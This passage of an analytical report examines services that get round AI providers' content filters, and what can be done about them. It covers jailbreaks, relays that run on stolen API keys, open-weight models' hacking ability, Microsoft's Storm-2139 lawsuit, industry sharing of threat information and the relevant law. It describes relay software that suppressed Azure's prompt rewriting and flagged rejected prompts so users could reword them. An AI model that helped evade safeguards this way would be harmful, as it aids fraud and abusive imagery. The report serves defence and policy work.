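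None of these systems would cover requests sent to another company. Dividing a project among providers is like account pooling, except that no single provider can link all the accounts. *BinaryShield* (2025) proposes that services share coded fingerprints of malicious prompts without revealing the prompts themselves. This could help them recognise a repeated jailbreak, but it would help less with requests that look harmless to every service. It also wouldn't reveal what someone does with a model on a private computer.

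### When the alternative is not good enough

In the example with three providers, 49% of prohibited requests got an answer, but some of those answers might be useless. Switching to another provider's model gets around a filter only if that model can also do the task.

Suppose a strong model's filter blocks 95% of prohibited requests, while an uncensored model answers all of them. The table gives an invented probability that each model's answer works. The last two columns show how often someone who asks both models gets at least one working answer, assuming the models fail independently.

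| Task | Strong model succeeds | Uncensored model succeeds | Working answer without filter | Working answer with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple phishing email | 95% | 90% | over 99% | 90% |
| Moderately difficult program | 90% | 40% | 94% | 43% |
| Attack on a well-defended network | 80% | 2% | 80% | 6% |
| Same attack after the uncensored model improves | 80% | 60% | 92% | 62% |

The filter makes little difference to the phishing email, because the uncensored model can write one almost as well as the filtered model. It prevents most of the network attacks while the uncensored model is much weaker, but becomes much less effective when that model improves.

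This argument also depends on the filter holding. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that, in early 2026, attackers had not achieved "breakthrough capabilities" against the core security logic of frontier models (the most capable models available). But Google made the statement while discussing attacks on the software around AI models, and it sells one of the models concerned. Attackers have also used false expert roles with Gemini, and AISI's experts have jailbroken every system they tested. Google's statement is therefore better evidence that attackers lacked a reliable general method for jailbreaking these models than that they could not jailbreak them at all.

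The newest models have a large advantage in at least one difficult test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network had stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

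AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test shows what an attacker might gain by defeating those safeguards. Someone refused by Astra could not have got the same result from GPT-5.6 Sol, even without a filter. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI reported results only for OpenAI's models and planned to test other companies' models later, so the test does not rule out that a competing or open-weight model could do the same.

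### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers often measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. If an open-weight model released in June performs as well as the best closed model from February, it is four months behind.

AISI used this method to compare hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also used a simulated company network with about 20 computers, where a complete attack required 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that test as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for models released from January to September 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

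Other estimates vary with the test.

| Source | Ability tested | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The October 2026 estimate, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. It does not necessarily mean the gap has widened since AISI's study, because the two groups used different tests.

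*How far behind are open models?* found that, across 17 tests of various abilities, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by eight to ten months on private tests but only four to six on public ones. One possible reason is that developers can train or adjust their models for questions they have already seen. Estimates based on public tests may therefore understate the gap.

A gap of a few months can be large when models improve quickly. Epoch AI compared the four-month gap it found in general ability to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In mid-2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

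GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, is the strongest evidence against relying on this gap. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that the model can find a way to exploit software and build a complete working attack without human help. Only that April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model it considered able to do this at a sophisticated level. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

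Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer and has a commercial interest in presenting open-weight models as less safe. But independent researchers have also found that GLM-5.3 can build serious attacks. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developer had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the flaws behind the fixes and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. Starting from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, so this result does not show that GLM-5.3 can match the best closed models at every kind of attack.

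### Which harms a strong filter reduces

A single provider's filter is most useful against attacks that need the best available model, such as breaking into well-defended networks or finding software flaws that weaker models miss. An attacker who can't get past the filter has to use a less capable model, do more of the work themselves, or give up. The filter can still fail if the attacker finds a jailbreak or splits the work into parts that look harmless.

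When one provider filters requests for phishing text and simple malicious code, the people it blocks mainly switch to other models. In AISI's fraud tests, larger or newer models were not consistently more helpful. The uncensored Llama model that gave the most ready-to-use answers had only 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. Answers from the two uncensored models were ready to use or better 22.5% of the time, compared with 5.6% across all 14 models. Most of their answers still fell short of that standard, so some people who switch will get poor results.

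Criminals sometimes choose a small model even when a provider offers larger ones. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes Android malware that sent information about a phone's screen to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, and used the answers to decide where to tap. Google disabled the resources behind the attack. But the malware's operators could replace its API key remotely, and a small model from another company might have done the same job.

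Blocking these simpler requests still adds work for the user and keeps the provider from directly helping with a crime. But it may also push the user to a model that no provider can monitor.

A filter mainly delays more difficult attacks. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and an open-weight model gains it in July, the filter can delay widespread access by up to six months. AISI describes this delay as time for defenders to prepare. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

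After a flaw is found, the developer has to fix it and users have to install the update. Suppose this takes four months. With a six-month gap, users have the update two months before attackers get an open-weight model that can exploit the flaw, but with a two-month gap, attackers get the model two months before users have the update. The Firefox experiment shows that publishing a fix can also help attackers find the flaw.

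Price can also make open-weight models more attractive. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models it matched. If the capability gap closed, an attacker could get equal help for less money and without a provider watching. A filter on one company's API would then do little to prevent even the most difficult attacks. But the gap could widen again. AISI warned that its results did not show whether open-weight models would match the large improvements closed models made in April 2026.

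## Legal action and defences shared between companies

A provider can revoke an operator's keys itself, but it needs the help of courts, police and other businesses to have the operator arrested or their website removed from another company's servers. Microsoft sought such help against Storm-2139, a group it accuses of reselling access to AI models through stolen keys.

### The Storm-2139 case

In July 2024, Microsoft found someone using a customer's stolen API key to make sexual images of celebrities. It revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board.

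The keys gave access to Azure OpenAI Service, including OpenAI's image generator DALL-E. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group used two programs. One let people describe an image in a simple form without writing code. The other relayed their requests to Azure with the stolen keys and returned the images. The software also tried to stop Azure from rewriting prompts to make them safer, and it reported which prompts the filter had rejected. According to Microsoft's investigators, users reworded rejected prompts and told each other what worked. Microsoft says the group made thousands of harmful images.

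Microsoft does not know how the group got every key. It says customers had left some of them exposed in public.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the group into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the tools. Providers adapted them and supplied them, often at several price levels, to users, who made the images.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on, and unsealed the case in January 2025. Some members then published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and others emailed the lawyers to blame each other. One email described a relay with more than 3,500 users, but the sender was accusing the people who ran it, so the figure may be exaggerated.

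In February 2025 Microsoft named four people: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified people in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its claims against the person in Illinois for the same reason, but kept the right to sue later.

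The amended complaint makes seven claims.

| Legal claim | What Microsoft alleges |
|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Using Azure's computers without permission |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), circumvention | Getting around the controls on Microsoft's copyrighted software |
| DMCA, trafficking | Supplying other people with the means to do so |
| Lanham Act (trademarks) | Distributing images with hidden data that named Microsoft as their source |
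| Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO) | Running a continuing criminal enterprise based on fraud |
| Trespass to chattels | Interfering with Microsoft's computers |
| Tortious interference | Using up money that customers had paid under their contracts |

Microsoft says it could seek $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations under each DMCA claim, a total of $500,000 to $6.25 million per claim. The RICO claim would let it recover three times its losses.

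The trafficking and RICO claims can apply to people who supply the tools but never use Azure. Microsoft names Yuen only in these two claims. It alleges that he adapted the relay software for Google's cloud and had what appeared to be stolen Google keys.

Microsoft's trademark claim depends on a safety feature, the hidden data that Azure adds to each image to show that AI made it. This data helped investigators trace many of the group's images. The group's software could also remove it.

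No outcome has been reported in the case, and Microsoft's accusations remain unproven. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), a page that follows the case, lists no news coverage after January 2025. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, which covers the company's cases up to June 2026, mentions the seizure but no judgment or arrest. There may have been court filings or criminal investigations that neither page covers.

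### What the suit achieved

Microsoft says seizing the website cut off the group's income. The suit also revealed names and turned members against each other, which gave investigators more evidence.

Revoking the keys may have done more than legal action to stop the images. Microsoft states in the complaint that the group would have kept using the stolen credentials after September 2024, about three months before the company sued, if it had not cancelled and replaced them. It also alleges that some of the fraud continued until at least January 2025, so the group may have had other keys.

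A civil court cannot imprison anyone, and Microsoft may struggle to collect damages abroad. Criminal charges in the United States would also be hard to pursue, because the country has no extradition treaty with Iran or Vietnam and its agreement with Hong Kong has been suspended since 2020. Of the four people named, only Krysiak appears to live somewhere that has a working extradition treaty with the United States.

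The suit also did not end the trade. In November 2026, Google was still describing underground markets for stolen AI credentials. In *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, the security expert Bruce Schneier had called the suit a positive move but was not sure it would matter in the end.

Other Microsoft cases show what more legal action can achieve, although these are the company's own reports.

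| Target | Action | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-1152, which sold fake Microsoft accounts | Seized its infrastructure in 2023 | Fraudulent sign-ups fell about 60% |
| Fake ONNX, which sold phishing kits | Seized 240 web domains in November 2024 | An Egyptian court sentenced members to two to three years in prison in February 2026 |
| RaccoonO365, which sold phishing kits | Seized 338 web domains in September 2025 | Arrests in Nigeria in December 2025 |

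The Storm-1152 case is the most relevant to bypass services because account pooling depends on a cheap supply of accounts, and fewer fake accounts should raise prices. However, Microsoft combined the seizure with better detection, so the 60% drop does not measure the effect of the legal action alone. Microsoft does not say how long the drop lasted.

In the two phishing cases, local authorities acted against people whom an American civil suit could not imprison. This took three months in one case and 15 months in the other. Storm-2139's members could still face charges at home if their governments chose to prosecute them.

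### What customers and other companies can do

Cloud customers can make keys harder to steal. Microsoft advises them to check code for keys before publishing it, avoid storing keys unencrypted, replace them regularly and monitor who has access. For live products, it recommends logging in through its identity system instead of using a permanent key. That system issues temporary credentials, so a thief has less time to use a stolen one.

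Customers also need a strict spending cap like the one Willison wants, because an alert helps only if someone reads it in time. At the rate in Google's main case, reading an alert an hour late would cost about $125,000.

Some of these precautions are contractual duties. Microsoft's customer agreement makes customers responsible for how people use their Azure products. Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services also requires customers to look for fraudulent users, limit what people can enter and receive, and test their applications. A travel agency whose chatbot answers anyone's programming questions could therefore be breaking its contract, as well as paying for strangers' use of the model.

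Multi-provider gateways have to protect many customers' keys. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attackers breaking into exposed gateway software and collecting the credentials. A gateway operator can reduce this risk by installing security updates quickly and keeping its control pages off the public internet. It can also send the provider a separate identifier for each customer, as OpenAI recommends to developers, so that the provider can block one bypass service without cutting off everyone else.

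Code-sharing sites can remove software built for abuse. Microsoft's GitHub bans projects that are designed to make non-consensual explicit images or that encourage making them. General-purpose relay software is harder to ban because honest businesses use it too. Existing copies still work after a project is removed, though removal may stop beginners from finding it or getting updates.

Chat platforms can close the channels and bots through which sellers reach customers. Keanu's and xzin0vich's services ran on Telegram, so losing their bots would have interrupted both sales and use. But a seller can open another channel, and Reddit's ban on its main jailbreaking forum did not remove prompts members had already copied elsewhere.

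Payment companies can refuse to serve sellers, which would work best against relays that take PayPal or sell through shopping sites. Kriminal takes cryptocurrency, which customers can send without a payment company, although police can sometimes trace it or ask an exchange to freeze it. There are no figures on how much either measure reduces sales of bypass services.

### How AI companies share information

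In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, reached a voluntary agreement to share information about threats. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The companies may share weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks, and information about people trying to get unauthorised access. They may also share evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping to develop biological weapons. These categories appear to cover details of a relay that uses stolen keys. A company that receives information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving its filters, testing models or detecting misuse.

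By February 2026, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and details of security flaws, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. They had also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use requests about biology and computer security. The Forum says the exchanges have led to concrete improvements, but it has not published how many jailbreaks members blocked or how many accounts they closed as a result.

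By warning each other, companies could more quickly block a jailbreak that works on several of their models. If three providers each have an independent one-in-nine chance of noticing it on any given day, each takes nine days on average, but the first to notice takes a little over three. If that provider warns the others immediately, all three can start work on a fix then. The warning helps less if the jailbreak works on only one model or the operator can quickly reword it.

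xAI and Mistral AI, whose models Kriminal and the later WormGPT bots used, are not members. The Forum plans to try sharing with other AI companies, but a warning that stays among its six members would not reach either of them.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies have started sharing information through the Forum to detect competitors who break their terms by collecting answers to train other models. Some relay customers do this too, so the same evidence could help identify relays. Copying also gives the companies a commercial reason to cooperate, beyond safety.

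In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety issues, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Two months later, the Forum proposed a common severity rating for jailbreaks that takes into account how much ability a jailbreak adds, how widely it works and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, 2026). A shared scale could help companies decide which warnings to act on first. It could also reflect the danger of bypass services, which make even complicated jailbreaks easy for customers to use.

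### Why companies hold back

Prompts and account records can contain personal data, business secrets or details of a victim whose API key was stolen. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for sharing personal data. Network security can be one, but companies may share only what they need for that purpose. They can reduce the risk of exposing sensitive information by sharing a jailbreak's text without the account details, though this makes it harder to identify accounts run by the same operator.

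Details of a successful attack can also reveal how a company's filter works. A competitor could use that information in its own product or marketing, and a leak could help attackers. The Forum adds that companies may keep a problem to themselves if sharing it could expose them to a lawsuit or require them to report it to a regulator.

Competition law restricts some agreements between rivals, so a reseller could accuse providers of an illegal boycott if they jointly refused to supply it. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director asked Congress for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill meant to keep antitrust law from discouraging legitimate security work.

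Others think the companies need less protection. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller) argues that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

Much of the antitrust debate concerns whether competitors may agree to slow or coordinate the release of new abilities. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put this question to its contributors. Sharing the text of a jailbreak is much easier to defend, because it does not restrict what anyone sells. The Forum's members have done so for more than a year under rules designed to comply with antitrust law, though legal uncertainty may slow them down. A joint list of banned customers would carry more legal risk than a warning that each company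 assesses for itself.

### Which laws apply to bypass services

In the United States, an operator who knowingly uses stolen API keys faces the clearest legal risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers unauthorised access, and other federal laws cover fraud with stolen credentials. A 2013 EU directive on cyberattacks requires EU countries to criminalise serious cases of unauthorised access to computer systems. It also covers people who knowingly supply passwords or purpose-built software for such attacks.

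The law is less clear about an operator who jailbreaks a model through a paid account in their own name. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled that people do not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by misusing information they are allowed to access. The provider could still close the account and sue for breach of contract. Prosecutors could charge an operator who knowingly helped a customer commit fraud or another crime.

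The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act would apply to people who published images like Storm-2139's, but it does not criminalize selling the access used to create them.

Fewer laws tell providers how to protect their models. The table separates legal duties from contracts and voluntary commitments.

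| Rule | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them against attacks, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary | Gives developers a detailed way to show that they comply with the Act |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Binding state law | Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents |
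| Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services | Binding on customers by contract | Customers must limit misuse of their applications |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Voluntary | Lets members share information about threats |

The AI Act's duties for these models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine developers followed a year later. A company that does not sign the code must still obey the Act, but has to show compliance in another way.

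Neither the AI Act nor California's law requires a provider to block every jailbreak. Both focus on very large harms. The California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A jailbreak that helps with ordinary phishing would usually fall far below that threshold. Providers mostly decide for themselves how strictly to filter such requests.

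### Objections

Security researchers worry that laws against bypassing safeguards could also apply to them. In its DMCA claim against Storm-2139, Microsoft objects to both the use of stolen keys and the bypassing of Azure's content filter. If a court ruled that bypassing the filter alone violated the DMCA, a company might be able to sue a researcher who jailbroke a model through a legitimate account.

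The Storm-2139 case is weak evidence that Microsoft would sue good-faith researchers, because the company accused every user it sued of knowingly using unauthorised access. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but this policy does not stop private companies from suing. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a DMCA exemption for research on AI safeguards, finding that researchers' difficulties came mainly from the platforms' control over access. A written promise from providers not to sue or ban good-faith researchers would deal with both the legal risk and the risk of losing access. Invitation-only tests and bug bounties help, but they let the company choose who may test its systems and what they may test.

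Closing relays also hurts people who want ordinary help from a model that is not sold in their country. The Russian student whose timetable chatbot ran on stolen credentials was not trying to get prohibited output. Three of the users Microsoft sued also do not appear to have made anything that broke its content rules, though Microsoft alleges they knew their access was illegal.

Access that a stranger is paying for does harm even when the requests are harmless. A relay that uses stolen keys does more damage than one that buys its own accounts and only breaks a regional restriction, so police have better reasons to pursue it. Providers could also reduce demand for relays by selling in more countries where the law allows it. Where it does not, an open-weight model is often a legal alternative, though usually a weaker one.

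Shared warnings can also spread mistakes. A security company wrongly banned by one provider can normally switch to another, but if all the large providers act on the same warning, the company may lose access everywhere without knowing who accused it. Each provider should therefore check the evidence against its own records before closing an account, and give the customer a way to appeal. These checks take time, though, which helps operators with spare accounts.
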